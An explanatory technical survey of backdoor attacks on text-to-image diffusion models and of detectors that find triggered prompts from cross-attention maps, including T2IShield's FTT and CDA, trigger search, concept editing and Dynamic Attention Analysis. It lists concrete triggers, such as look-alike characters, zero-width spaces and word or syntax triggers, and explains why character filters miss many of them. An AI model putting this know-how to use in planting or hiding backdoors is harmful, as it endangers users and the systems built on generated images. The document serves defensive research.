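# Detecting backdoored prompts in text-to-image models from attention maps and text embeddings

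## How a prompt steers image generation and how a backdoor alters it

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. The best-known open example is Stable Diffusion, released publicly in 2022. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. A backdoor in such a model is a hidden behaviour that somebody has planted and that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, which can be a particular character, word, phrase, sentence structure or meaning. On any other prompt, the model draws what the user asked for. *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark for backdoors in diffusion models, uses much the same definition, in which a backdoored model performs normally on clean inputs and produces malicious content on inputs that carry the trigger.

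*Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) was the first to demonstrate a backdoor in a text-to-image model. Its tampered copy of Stable Diffusion drew boats on a lake when the prompt asked for them. When a Cyrillic "о" replaced a Latin "o" in the same prompt, a change no reader would notice, the model drew the singer Rick Astley. The target was a joke, but the same mechanism could produce pornography, violence or images that discriminate against a group. *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues) studies backdoors that give images a hidden bias, which could sway public opinion. A backdoor can also harm people who never see the images. *EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that draws speed limit signs whenever the prompt mentions a stop sign. Anyone who trained a traffic-sign recogniser on those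 images would build the error into it.

A prompt is backdoored if it contains the trigger for a backdoor in the model that receives it, and benign if it contains no trigger. To tell them apart, a defender can examine the text, the finished image, or the values the model computes in between. Detectors that rely on these intermediate values use text embeddings and cross-attention maps, and understanding both requires some knowledge of how the model turns text into an image.

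### From words to pixels

Stable Diffusion has three main parts: a text encoder, an image autoencoder and a denoising network called a U-Net (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023, *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*).

The text encoder first splits the prompt into tokens, which are entries in a fixed dictionary. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word is split into several, as when "diffusion" becomes "dif" and "fusion". The encoder adds a beginning-of-sequence token before the first word and an end-of-sequence (EOS) token after the last, so the six words of the example make eight tokens. It then pads the sequence to a standard length of 77 tokens. Tokenization uses character codes, so a Latin "o" and a Cyrillic "о" lead to different tokens even though they look alike.

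Next, the encoder turns the tokens into the text embedding, a list of vectors with one per token. The encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. Each vector reflects both its token and the words before it, so "cat" after "beautiful" has a slightly different vector from "cat" alone. The EOS token comes after all the words, and its vector serves as a summary of the whole prompt. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a detector on the EOS token's role as a summary.

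The U-Net does the drawing. It works on a compressed version of the image, the latent representation, because full-size images would cost far more computation. In training, the developers add random noise ε to the latent representation of a captioned image and adjust the network until it can predict that noise. The quantity to minimise is the average of

‖ε(zₜ, t, c) − ε‖²

where zₜ is the noisy latent representation at step t, c is the text embedding of the caption, and ε(zₜ, t, c) is the network's prediction. To generate a new picture, the process runs in reverse. It begins with pure noise, and at every denoising step the network predicts the noise and the sampling procedure takes some of it away. Fifty steps are a common setting. At each step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt ∅, and the procedure combines them:

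ε(zₜ, t, ∅) + s · [ε(zₜ, t, c) − ε(zₜ, t, ∅)]

The bracketed term contains the prompt's entire contribution. When the guidance scale s is 1, the result is the prediction made with the prompt, and a larger s pushes the image further towards the prompt. A trigger is part of the prompt, so its influence grows with s like that of any other word. After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder expands the latent representation into a full-size image.

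### Cross-attention, and one map for each token

The text embedding enters the U-Net through cross-attention layers. Each of them computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The layer computes the queries Q by multiplying the U-Net's current features for each region of the image by a learned matrix, W_Q. It computes the keys K and values V by multiplying the text embedding by two other learned matrices, W_K and W_V. Each query and key vector has length d, and dividing by √d keeps their dot products from growing too large.

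Suppose the layer treats the picture as a 16 by 16 grid of regions, the size Wang and colleagues use in their 2025 detector. Q then has 256 rows, one per region, and K has one row per token. The product QKᵀ has a row for each region and a column for each token, and each entry measures how well the region's query matches the token's key. Softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to one. In a region where the cat's head is forming, "cat" might have a weight of 0.5, "beautiful" 0.1 and the other tokens the remaining 0.4. Multiplying by V gives each region a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors, which guides what the U-Net draws there.

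Each row of the table corresponds to one of the 256 regions, and each column holds one token's weight in every region. Arranging a column's values in the 16 by 16 grid of regions gives that token's cross-attention map. The example prompt has eight such maps at every denoising step. In an untampered model, the map for "cat" tends to have high values where the cat appears, and the map for "people" where the people stand.

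Each row of attention weights adds up to one, so when a trigger gains weight, the other tokens together lose the same amount. Q changes from step to step as the image takes shape, but K and V depend only on the prompt and stay the same throughout. A detector that compares keys and values therefore doesn't need to generate an image, while one that uses attention maps has to run at least part of the generation.

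The formula also shows where a backdoor can act. It can change the text embedding, so that the keys and values are computed from the wrong vectors. It can change W_K and W_V, so that a correct embedding produces the wrong keys and values. Or it can change the U-Net's weights more widely. In any of these cases, a trigger can leave traces in the attention maps. However, the maps show only the attention weights, not the values they multiply, and some backdoors leave few traces.

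### The attacker's position and the defender's

Training a text-to-image model from scratch is too expensive for most people and companies, so they download one from a sharing platform such as Hugging Face or Civitai, or download a small add-on for a model they already have. In nearly all this research, the attacker tampers with a model and then publishes it, perhaps under an address that resembles the original developer's. The attacker has full control over the model only until its release, and does not know which prompts people will type. The trigger may be an ordinary phrase that users write on their own. Struppek and colleagues also point out that a malicious tool for automatically "improving" prompts could insert a trigger.

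The defender is the person or company that runs the downloaded model. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the first detector for backdoored prompts in text-to-image models, assumes that the defender can read and change the model's parameters but does not know whether it contains a backdoor, and therefore knows neither the trigger nor the target. Anyone who downloads a model has white-box access, which means they can read its parameters and internal activations. Customers of a hosted service, who send text and receive a picture, do not have this access. Many detectors also need a benign reference set, a collection of clean prompts from which the defender learns what normal values look like. This is easy to obtain because many collections of captions and prompts are public.

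Testing a model's ordinary behaviour before using it reveals almost nothing about whether it has a backdoor. In the EvilEdit experiments, the tampered model scored 16.29 on the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of image quality on which lower is better, against 16.16 for the clean model. Retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor either. When Zhai and colleagues trained a backdoored model for another 10,000 steps on ordinary data, the backdoor still worked. Checking each prompt as it arrives avoids the need to find or remove the backdoor beforehand.

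Backdoors also have benign uses. Struppek and colleagues used the technique to make a text encoder ignore words associated with nudity, and model owners can plant a harmless backdoor as a watermark to prove that a copy is theirs. A detector would flag these triggers too.

### The attacks that appear in the tests

Most tests of these detectors use one of six attacks. Besides Rickrolling and EvilEdit, mentioned earlier, these include BadT2I, by Zhai and colleagues. *VillanDiffusion*, by Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), is a general framework for backdoors in diffusion models, whether or not they take text prompts. Its text-to-image version is stored in a LoRA file, a small set of extra weights that adapts a large model and that users often share separately. In *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023)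 showed that the methods people use to teach a model what their own dog or backpack looks like can also attach a false meaning to a phrase. Zhang and colleagues designed the newest attack, IBA, in 2025 to evade the detectors that existed then. Its trigger is the grammatical pattern of the sentence.

| Attack | Component altered | Type of trigger | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Text encoder | Look-alike character | A Cyrillic "о" in a prompt about boats on a lake | Rick Astley |
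| VillanDiffusion | LoRA add-on | Word | "latte" anywhere in the prompt | A preset picture |
| BadT2I | U-Net, through poisoned training data | Invisible character or phrase | A zero-width space before "motorbike parks under a tree" | A bicycle in place of the motorbike |
| EvilEdit | Key and value matrices in cross-attention | Phrase | "beautiful cat" | A zebra |
| Personalization | A new token's embedding, or the U-Net | Phrase | "beautiful car" | One particular Chow Chow dog |
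| IBA | Text encoder | Sentence structure | "The child at table drew on big paper" | A preset scene |

The attacks differ in how much of the model they change. EvilEdit alters 2.2% of the U-Net's parameters, while BadT2I retrains the whole network. They also differ in how they can change the image. BadT2I has three forms, which add a small fixed patch to the corner of the image, replace one object with another, or impose a style such as black-and-white photography. The object form depends on a word's meaning rather than its spelling. After training on "dog" and "cat", a model given the trigger and "puppy" drew a kitten, although "puppy" had never appeared in the training.

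A trigger does not always produce the attacker's target. In the EvilEdit paper, Wang and colleagues compared four of the attacks by counting how often the target appeared in 1,000 images. The rate was 100% for EvilEdit, 98.4% for Rickrolling, 69.8% for Personalization and 47.5% for BadT2I. These failures complicate the testing of detectors, because a prompt that contains a trigger may still produce the image the user wanted. For their 2025 tests, Wang and colleagues kept only prompts whose images matched the attacker's target according to two separate image-and-text models, so detector scores on that set apply only to attacks that worked.

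### Universal and class-specific backdoors

For detection, the most useful way to sort attacks is by how much of the image the trigger controls. In *Fine-grained Prompt Screening*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues distinguish universal backdoors, which override the whole prompt, from class-specific ones, which change one kind of object and leave the rest of the image as requested.

Given the earlier prompt "a beautiful cat walking among people", a model with the EvilEdit backdoor from the table generates a zebra walking among people. The words outside the trigger keep their usual effect. "Cat" without "beautiful" still produces a cat, and "beautiful" before another noun doesn't trigger the backdoor. Xu and colleagues also planted a Personalization backdoor on the same phrase, which turned the cat into a backpack. If "beautiful cat" triggered a universal backdoor, the people would vanish too, and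 every prompt containing the phrase would produce much the same preset picture.

Xu and colleagues count Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion as universal, and Personalization and EvilEdit as class-specific. The object form of BadT2I is also class-specific. IBA's targets are complete scenes, such as a cat by a lake at sunset, so it is universal by this definition. Some attacks fit neither category. A second version of Rickrolling only adds an attribute to the picture, and the patch and style forms of BadT2I replace neither the scene nor an object.

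A trigger that suppresses every other word in the prompt has to change the model's internal activity drastically, which a trigger that only replaces a cat with a zebra doesn't need to do. Consistent with this, *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* (2025) measured neuron activity and found that BadT2I and EvilEdit triggers stood out less from ordinary words than Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion triggers did.

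### Why a character filter is not enough

The simplest defence would be to scan prompts for odd characters, and this works against some attacks. Wang and colleagues list all thirty triggers from their 2025 tests, six for each of five attacks (Personalization was not among them). Four of the six Rickrolling triggers are Cyrillic, Armenian or Greek letters, which a filter that rejects non-Latin letters would stop. The other two, "õ" and "á", are accented Latin letters. A stricter filter that accepts only unaccented letters would catch those as well, but it would also reject "café" and "São Paulo". All six BadT2I triggers use the zero-width space, a character that takes up no room on the screen. English prompts rarely need it, so a filter can remove it with little loss.

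The strict filter would thus stop twelve of the thirty triggers and let the other eighteen through. The VillanDiffusion triggers include "latte", "coffee" and "github", which a defender who does not know the trigger has no reason to forbid. A spell checker might flag the EvilEdit triggers on the list, such as "tq dog", but the attack also works with ordinary words. The standard trigger in the original EvilEdit experiments was "beautiful cat", and forbidding either word separately would not make sense because only the combination is dangerous. One version of BadT2I also uses a plain phrase as its trigger, "I love diffusion" at the start of the prompt.

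IBA's backdoored prompts are the hardest to detect by their words alone. In the 2025 tests, "The child drew on big paper at table" is benign, while "The child at table drew on big paper" is backdoored. Both contain the same eight words, so no list of forbidden characters or words can tell them apart.

Struppek and colleagues wrote in 2022 that scanning for non-Latin characters would probably fail against emojis and acronyms. They expected methods that examine the model's activations to work better.

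### How the tests score a detector

A detector scores each prompt and flags it if the score falls on the suspicious side of a threshold. Researchers run the detector on a mixture of backdoored and benign prompts and count its mistakes. Suppose higher scores are more suspicious and the detector flags any prompt that scores 6 or more. If five backdoored prompts score 9, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five benign prompts score 7, 5, 3, 1 and 0, the detector flags three backdoored prompts and the benign one that scored 7.

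- Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are backdoored: 3 of 4, or 75%.
- Recall is the share of backdoored prompts that the detector catches: 3 of 5, or 60%.
- The false positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it wrongly flags: 1 of 5, or 20%.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or 66.7%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a detector cannot earn a high F1 score by doing well on only one of them.

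All four figures depend on the threshold. With a threshold of 4, the detector catches four of the five backdoored prompts but also flags two benign ones. Recall rises to 80%, the false positive rate doubles to 40%, and the F1 score becomes 72.7%.

AUROC, which some papers shorten to AUC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored prompt gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen benign one. The example has 25 pairs of one backdoored and one benign prompt, and the backdoored prompt gets the more suspicious score in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 76%. Random guessing would give 50%. A value well below 50% means that the score is informative but reversed, because it tends to rate benign prompts as more suspicious than backdoored ones.

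AUROC and F1 can differ sharply for the same detector. In the 2025 tests by Wang and colleagues, one of the older detectors from T2IShield reached an AUROC of 94.12% against IBA but an F1 score of only 0.71%. Its scores ranked the prompts well, but with the fixed threshold it classified nearly all the backdoored ones as benign. A high AUROC therefore shows that the signal separates backdoored prompts from benign ones, but using that signal in practice depends on setting a suitable threshold without having seen the attack.

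Precision, and therefore F1, also depends on the proportion of prompts that are backdoored, unlike recall, the false positive rate and AUROC. Test sets usually contain as many backdoored prompts as benign ones, but triggers would be rare in real use. Suppose the detector from the example, with its threshold at 6, screened 10,000 prompts of which ten were backdoored. It would catch about six of the backdoored prompts and wrongly flag about 2,000 benign ones, so its precision would drop from 75% to 0.3%.

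## Attention maps that become too similar

DisDet, an earlier detector for diffusion models by Sui and colleagues, examined the random noise from which generation starts. It caught nearly every attack that hid its trigger in that noise, but it cannot detect a trigger in the prompt, which leaves the noise unchanged. T2IShield, which Wang and colleagues presented at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024, instead checks the cross-attention maps for traces of the trigger.

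In the paper's example prompt, "blonde man with glasses near beach", each word had its own attention map, which followed the word's meaning, when there was no trigger. After a Rickrolling trigger (the old Cyrillic letter "Ѵ") or a VillanDiffusion trigger ("latte") was added, the maps of all the words took on much the same shape. The paper calls this the "Assimilation Phenomenon" because the trigger makes the other tokens' attention resemble its own.

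Their explanation is that a trigger can force a preset picture only by suppressing the other words. They offer this as an intuition and do not test it separately, but it fits how both attacks work. Rickrolling trains the text encoder to give any prompt with the trigger nearly the same text embedding as the attacker's target prompt. The vector at the position of "glasses" then carries little information about glasses, so its map need not follow them. VillanDiffusion does not change the text encoder, so "glasses" enters the U-Net as a normal word and the add-on weights have to override it there.

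This difference may explain why VillanDiffusion produces weaker assimilation. Rickrolling makes the tokens' maps similar in both shape and strength, while VillanDiffusion makes the shapes similar but leaves some tokens receiving much more attention than others, as in a benign prompt. Both attacks are universal backdoors, and a class-specific backdoor need not make the maps alike.

T2IShield includes two alternative detectors for assimilation. One measures only how much the maps differ, while the other also accounts for how they differ.

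### Measuring the spread of the maps

Frobenius Norm Threshold Truncation (FTT) reduces all the maps to one number. The model generates the image in 50 denoising steps, and the detector records every token's map at each step. For each token i, it averages the 50 maps into a single map M⁽ⁱ⁾. It then averages these across the L tokens of the prompt to get a mean map M̄, and calculates how far the tokens' maps lie from that mean:

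F = (1/L) · Σᵢ ‖M⁽ⁱ⁾ − M̄‖

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which here is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matching cells in the two maps. F gets smaller as the maps become more alike, and FTT flags the prompt if F is below 2.5.

A toy example with three tokens and a 2 by 2 grid shows how the measure behaves. The table lists the attention in each map's four cells.

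| Situation | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Spread F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each token has its own cell | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.82 |
| Same cell, different strengths | 0.6, 0, 0, 0 | 0.3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.18 |
| Identical maps | ⅓, 0, 0, 0 | ⅓, 0, 0, 0 | ⅓, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

When each token has its own cell, the mean map is ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0. Token 1's map differs from the mean by ⅔ in one cell and by ⅓ in two others, so its distance is √(4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9), or about 0.82. The other two tokens are the same distance from the mean, so F is also about 0.82. Identical maps all equal their mean, so their spread is zero. Real maps have many more than four cells, so these values can't be compared with the threshold of 2.5.

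The middle row resembles VillanDiffusion, where the maps have the same shape but differ in strength. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in real prompts when they plotted F for 3,000 benign and 3,000 backdoored ones. The backdoored prompts formed two humps, with Rickrolling at the low end and VillanDiffusion nearer to the benign prompts. Much of the VillanDiffusion hump overlapped with the benign prompts, so no threshold on F can fully separate the two.

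Prompt length could also affect the score. Because the weights in each region add up to one, each token in a long prompt gets less attention on average, so a long benign prompt would tend to have a smaller spread than a short one. Wang and colleagues balanced the token lengths in the sample they used to study the threshold so that length wouldn't distort the comparison, but they apply the same threshold to prompts of every length.

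Wang and colleagues describe FTT as training-free in their code documentation. It has no weights to learn, but its threshold depends on examples of attacks. They chose a threshold of 2.5 because it gave the best average F1 score on Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion.

### Comparing the maps through their covariance

FTT cannot distinguish between two sets of maps with the same spread, even if the maps within each set vary in different ways. Covariance Discriminant Analysis (CDA) keeps more information about this variation. It uses an idea from image-set classification, in which a program recognises a face or an object from a set of pictures. Wang et al. (2012), in *Covariance Discriminative Learning*, described each set by its covariance matrix and found that the method worked well on noisy sets and sets of varying size. CDA treats the attention maps of one prompt as such a set.

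The detector first writes each averaged map as a single row of numbers, so a 16 by 16 map becomes a row of 256. Most of the values are close to zero, so CDA reduces each row to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Wang and colleagues tried several sizes and got the best results with 20. They expected fewer numbers to lose part of the signal and more to add noise.

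From the shortened rows sᵢ and their mean s̄, CDA computes the covariance matrix

C = 1/(L − 1) · Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)(sᵢ − s̄)ᵀ

C is a 20 × 20 matrix regardless of how many tokens the prompt contains, so prompts of different lengths can be compared. Its diagonal shows how much each of the 20 features varies from token to token, and the other entries show which features rise and fall together.

The last step is linear discriminant analysis, which learns from labelled examples. It finds a weighted sum of the inputs that separates benign and backdoored prompts as far as possible while keeping each group close together. The method assumes that the data can be added, subtracted and scaled like ordinary vectors, which is not fully true of covariance matrices. *Component SPD Matrices* (Chen and Wu, 2018) notes that multiplying such a matrix by a negative number gives a matrix that is not a valid covariance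 matrix. The valid matrices form a curved space, where straight-line distance is a poor measure of similarity.

CDA therefore takes the matrix logarithm of C before it classifies the prompt. Every covariance matrix can be written as C = UΣUᵀ, where the columns of U are the main directions of variation and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the amount of variance in each direction, called the eigenvalues. The logarithm changes only the eigenvalues:

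log(C) = U log(Σ) Uᵀ

The results are symmetric matrices, which do form an ordinary vector space. The logarithm also turns ratios into differences, so a drop in variance from 0.1 to 0.01 matters as much as a drop from 1 to 0.1. The classifier can therefore respond to directions in which the maps have almost stopped varying.

In the toy case, when each token has its own cell, the maps vary in two directions, with a variance of 0.5 in each. When all tokens share one cell and differ only in strength, the maps vary in a single direction, with a variance of about 0.06. FTT measures only the drop in spread. The covariance matrix also captures the loss of one direction of variation, which could help CDA recognise VillanDiffusion prompts even though their maps differ in strength.

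The matrix logarithm is undefined for short prompts, because C has eigenvalues of zero and zero has no logarithm. A set of L maps can vary in at most L − 1 directions, so C has at most L − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. The earlier example "a beautiful cat walking among people" has eight tokens, counting the start and end tokens, so at least 13 of its 20 eigenvalues are zero. A prompt needs at least 21 tokens to avoid zero eigenvalues. Wang and colleagues treat C as if all its eigenvalues were positive, and do not explain how CDA handles shorter prompts.

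The standard remedy in image-set research is to add a small amount to every eigenvalue. Chen and Wu add one thousandth of the sum of all the eigenvalues. Chu, Wang and Wu (2022) do the same in *Collaborative Representation for SPD Matrices with Application to Image-Set Classification*, and both groups credit the 2012 work on which CDA builds. CDA may well use this remedy too, but the resulting values would partly depend on the prompt's length. If the eigenvalues add up to 1, each zero becomes 0.001, which has a logarithm of about −6.9. An eight-token prompt would have at least 13 of these large negative values, and a 15-token prompt would have at least six. A classifier could partly learn to recognise short prompts instead of backdoored ones, although balancing the token lengths in the training data reduces this risk.

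Another drawback is that log(C) must be flattened into a vector before a standard classifier can use it. According to *Log-Euclidean Metric Learning on Symmetric Positive Definite Manifold* (2015), flattening these logarithms distorts their geometric structure and is inefficient when the matrices are large. The inefficiency hardly matters for a 20 by 20 matrix.

### Results on two universal backdoors

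Wang and colleagues tested both detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with sixteen triggers, eight for the Rickrolling attack and eight for VillanDiffusion. They planted the Rickrolling triggers in three models and each VillanDiffusion trigger in its own model. The prompts came from DiffusionDB, a collection written by real users. The researchers made backdoored versions by adding a trigger to a prompt or replacing one of its characters with a trigger.

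The training set had 3,000 backdoored and 3,000 benign prompts, and the test set had the same numbers. Half of the triggers appeared only in training and the other half only in the test, and the attacker's target images differed too. A detector could not succeed by memorising a trigger or its picture. Wang and colleagues reported these averages over the four test triggers of each attack:

| Detector | Attack | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
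|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTT | Rickrolling | 92.5% | 97.8% | 95.0% |
| FTT | VillanDiffusion | 66.1% | 95.8% | 78.0% |
| CDA | Rickrolling | 96.6% | 85.8% | 90.8% |
| CDA | VillanDiffusion | 80.2% | 95.0% | 86.9% |

Averaged over the two attacks, the F1 score was 86.5% for FTT and 88.9% for CDA, but the gap was larger on each attack separately. FTT did better on Rickrolling, where CDA missed about one backdoored prompt in seven. CDA did clearly better on VillanDiffusion. FTT also caught nearly all of the backdoored prompts in that attack, but about a third of the prompts it flagged were benign.

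The results also varied between triggers. CDA's F1 score on VillanDiffusion ranged from 77.9% for "anonymous" to 93.3% for "kitty". On Rickrolling, its lowest score was 85.2%, for a digit from the Odia script that looks like an "o". Each attack was tested with only four triggers, so different triggers could have shifted the averages by several points.

The VillanDiffusion scores matter more in practice, because the strict character filter described earlier would already stop all four Rickrolling test triggers.

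A defender may also face an attack that nobody had studied when the detector was set up. To simulate this, Wang and colleagues set up each detector with examples of one attack and tested it on the other. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Examples used for setup | FTT on Rickrolling | CDA on Rickrolling | FTT on VillanDiffusion | CDA on VillanDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling only | 96.7% | 93.0% | 77.5% | 79.0% |
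| VillanDiffusion only | 94.7% | 79.7% | 76.9% | 81.5% |
| Both | 95.0% | 90.8% | 78.0% | 86.9% |

FTT's scores barely changed when the threshold was set on VillanDiffusion instead of Rickrolling, but it missed fewer triggers and raised more false alarms. With the Rickrolling threshold, it detected 71.0% of the VillanDiffusion prompts, and 86.4% of its flags were correct. With the VillanDiffusion threshold, it detected 98.2%, but only 63.3% of its flags were correct.

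CDA depended more on its training examples. After training on VillanDiffusion alone, it caught only 67.6% of the Rickrolling prompts, although 98.9% of the prompts it flagged were backdoored. CDA learns what assimilation looks like in the attack it is trained on, and the more complete assimilation in Rickrolling apparently did not always match that pattern.

Even this transfer test was fairly easy, since both attacks are universal. When Wang and colleagues retested the detectors in 2025 on the class-specific attacks EvilEdit and BadT2I, neither detector ranked backdoored prompts above clean ones much more often than chance.

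Both detectors add little to the time it takes to make an image. On an RTX 4090 graphics card, FTT took 9.4 milliseconds per prompt and CDA took 11.7, not counting the 50 denoising steps that produce the maps. In the 2025 tests, which counted those steps, each detector needed about 3.2 seconds per prompt. Almost none of this time is wasted on a benign prompt, because the user wanted the image anyway. But the detectors flag a backdoored prompt only when the unwanted image is practically complete, so the operator can withhold the image but can't avoid the computation.

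### Finding the trigger and erasing it

A flag marks a prompt as suspicious but doesn't identify the word responsible. T2IShield tries to find this trigger by binary search. It splits the prompt in half and generates an image from the first half. If that image closely resembles the one from the full prompt, the search continues in the first half. If not, T2IShield tests the second half in the same way. It keeps halving until one token remains. If neither half reproduces the original image, T2IShield treats the flag as a false alarm.

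Suppose "latte" is the trigger and someone enters "a small dog on a sofa drinking latte", which produces the attacker's preset picture. The first half, "a small dog on", produces a dog, while the second half, "a sofa drinking latte", produces the preset picture, so the search splits the second half. Of the two resulting phrases, only "drinking latte" produces the preset picture, and of its two words, only "latte" does. If each word is one token, the search needs six images in addition to the one from the full prompt.

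Wang and colleagues tried comparing images with CLIP and with DINOv2, a model that learned to represent images without captions. CLIP gave better results at all five similarity thresholds they tested. With a threshold of 0.85, the search reached an F1 score of 86.4% on 1,000 backdoored and 1,000 benign prompts. The researchers suggest that CLIP did better because Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from it.

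The search assumes that half a prompt still produces the attacker's target as long as it contains the trigger. This assumption suits a universal backdoor with a one-token trigger. If the trigger is a phrase such as "beautiful cat", splitting the prompt between the two words would deactivate it, and the method would dismiss a correct warning as a false alarm. Even when the phrase stays whole, cutting "walking among people" from the prompt removes the people from the picture, so the new image may not resemble the old one closely enough. IBA's trigger is the structure of the whole sentence, so the search has no single token to find.

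The search can also mistakenly flag a word in a benign prompt as the trigger. If one word determines most of the picture, as "dog" might in "a dog, highly detailed", that word alone could produce an image similar enough to the full prompt's image to cause this error.

Wang and colleagues say the search could detect backdoored prompts by itself but is too slow. It took an average of 39.4 seconds per prompt on an older RTX 3080 card, compared with 14.0 seconds to generate an image, so they run it only on prompts that FTT or CDA has flagged. Where triggers are rare, most flagged prompts will be benign, and checking them will take up most of the search time.

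Once the search has found a trigger, the defender can remove its effect by editing the model. T2IShield does this with concept editing methods, which developers normally use to remove an artist's style or a kind of object from a model. The defender treats the trigger as the concept to remove and edits the model until the trigger has the same representation as an empty prompt.

The researchers compared two editing methods using 100 backdoored prompts for each of the sixteen triggers. ReFACT changes the text encoder, and Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes the cross-attention layers. They measured how often the attacker's target still appeared after editing, and used CLIP to score how closely the new images resembled those from the same prompts without the trigger. Higher scores mean closer matches.

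| Model | Attack success rate | Similarity to benign images |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| After UCE | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| After ReFACT | 0.01 | 0.85 |

ReFACT almost completely disabled the backdoors and largely restored the images. UCE stopped all eight Rickrolling triggers but had no effect on three VillanDiffusion triggers, "coffee", "kitty" and "mignneko". When UCE stopped an attack, it often damaged the image, so the similarity hardly improved. Without the similarity measure, a ruined image would have counted as a success because the target was missing. UCE was much faster, taking 5.4 seconds compared with 62.8 for ReFACT.

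Wang and colleagues suggest that many triggers are meaningless tokens, which an editing method can represent more easily in the text encoder than in cross-attention. ReFACT worked on VillanDiffusion even though that attack leaves the text encoder untouched. Once the encoder turns "latte" into the equivalent of an empty prompt, the tampered U-Net no longer receives the signal it responds to, although the backdoor remains in its weights.

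The success rate of 0.01 applies only to triggers that the defender has correctly identified. If the search misses the trigger, the backdoor stays active, and if it picks a harmless word instead, the edit damages the model's handling of that word.

Even a correct edit can make a model less useful when the trigger is an ordinary word. The similarity test compares the repaired image with one from a prompt that never contained the trigger, so a model that ignores "kitty" counts as repaired, although a user who types "kitty" probably wants a kitten. Most English-speaking users wouldn't miss an obscure Cyrillic letter, but they might need a word like "coffee" or "latte".

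## Attention that shifts too slowly during generation

FTT and CDA average each token's 50 attention maps before comparing them, so neither can use the timing of attention shifts during generation. In 2025, Wang and colleagues, who also developed T2IShield, proposed Dynamic Attention Analysis (DAA), a detector that does use this timing. It compares the maps from one denoising step to the next and looks for an EOS token whose attention changes too slowly. That December, their laboratory announced that *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* had accepted the work (VIPL, 2025).

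### The lag at the EOS token

Let Mᵢ(t) be the attention map of token i at denoising step t, in a prompt of L tokens that ends with the EOS token. The change in that map over one step is

ΔMᵢ(t) = Mᵢ(t+1) − Mᵢ(t)

Changes of this kind happen in every prompt as the picture takes shape, so DAA compares the EOS token with the others. The relative evolve rate is the change in the EOS map minus the average change in the rest:

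RER(t) = ΔM_EOS(t) − 1/(L−1) · Σᵢ ΔMᵢ(t)

The sum covers every token except EOS and is still a grid with one value per image region. To see how a trigger affects it, Wang and colleagues averaged the grids at each step, separately for 1,500 benign and 1,500 backdoored Rickrolling prompts. They then reduced each average to two numbers with principal component analysis and plotted it as a point. The points for the backdoored prompts lay closer together, which the researchers interpreted as slower change.

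They offer, as an intuition, an explanation based on the EOS token's role as a summary of the prompt. In a benign prompt, they suggest, attention focuses on the EOS token at first and then moves to the words that matter for each region. A backdoored model has learned to produce a fixed pattern, so its attention spreads to the other words more slowly.

The lag in Rickrolling may have a simpler cause. Its tampered encoder copies the target prompt's embedding position by position, and a target such as "a white teapot" fills only a few positions before the padding begins. In a longer user prompt, the vector at the EOS position would then resemble one of the target's padding vectors, so its attention map might not behave like that of a normal EOS token. Wang and colleagues do not test this possibility, and it could not explain the lag in attacks that do not modify the text encoder.

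### DAA-I: adding up the changes

The simpler version of the detector, DAA-I, reduces each change to a single number, its Frobenius norm. The "I" stands for independent, because the method treats each token's map separately. At each step it subtracts the average for the other tokens from the value for EOS, and it adds up the differences over a few early steps:

DAA-I = Σₜ [ ‖ΔM_EOS(t)‖ − 1/(L−1) · Σᵢ ‖ΔMᵢ(t)‖ ]

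A low score means that the EOS map changed less than the others did.

Here is one step of a toy example with a 2 by 2 grid and three tokens, excluding the start token. The three weights in each cell add up to one before and after the step.

| Prompt | Token | Map before | Map after | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | "cat" | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.141 |
| Benign | "people" | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.141 |
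| Benign | EOS | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.200 |
| Backdoored | "cat" | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.082 |
| Backdoored | "people" | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.082 |
| Backdoored | EOS | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | 0.040 |

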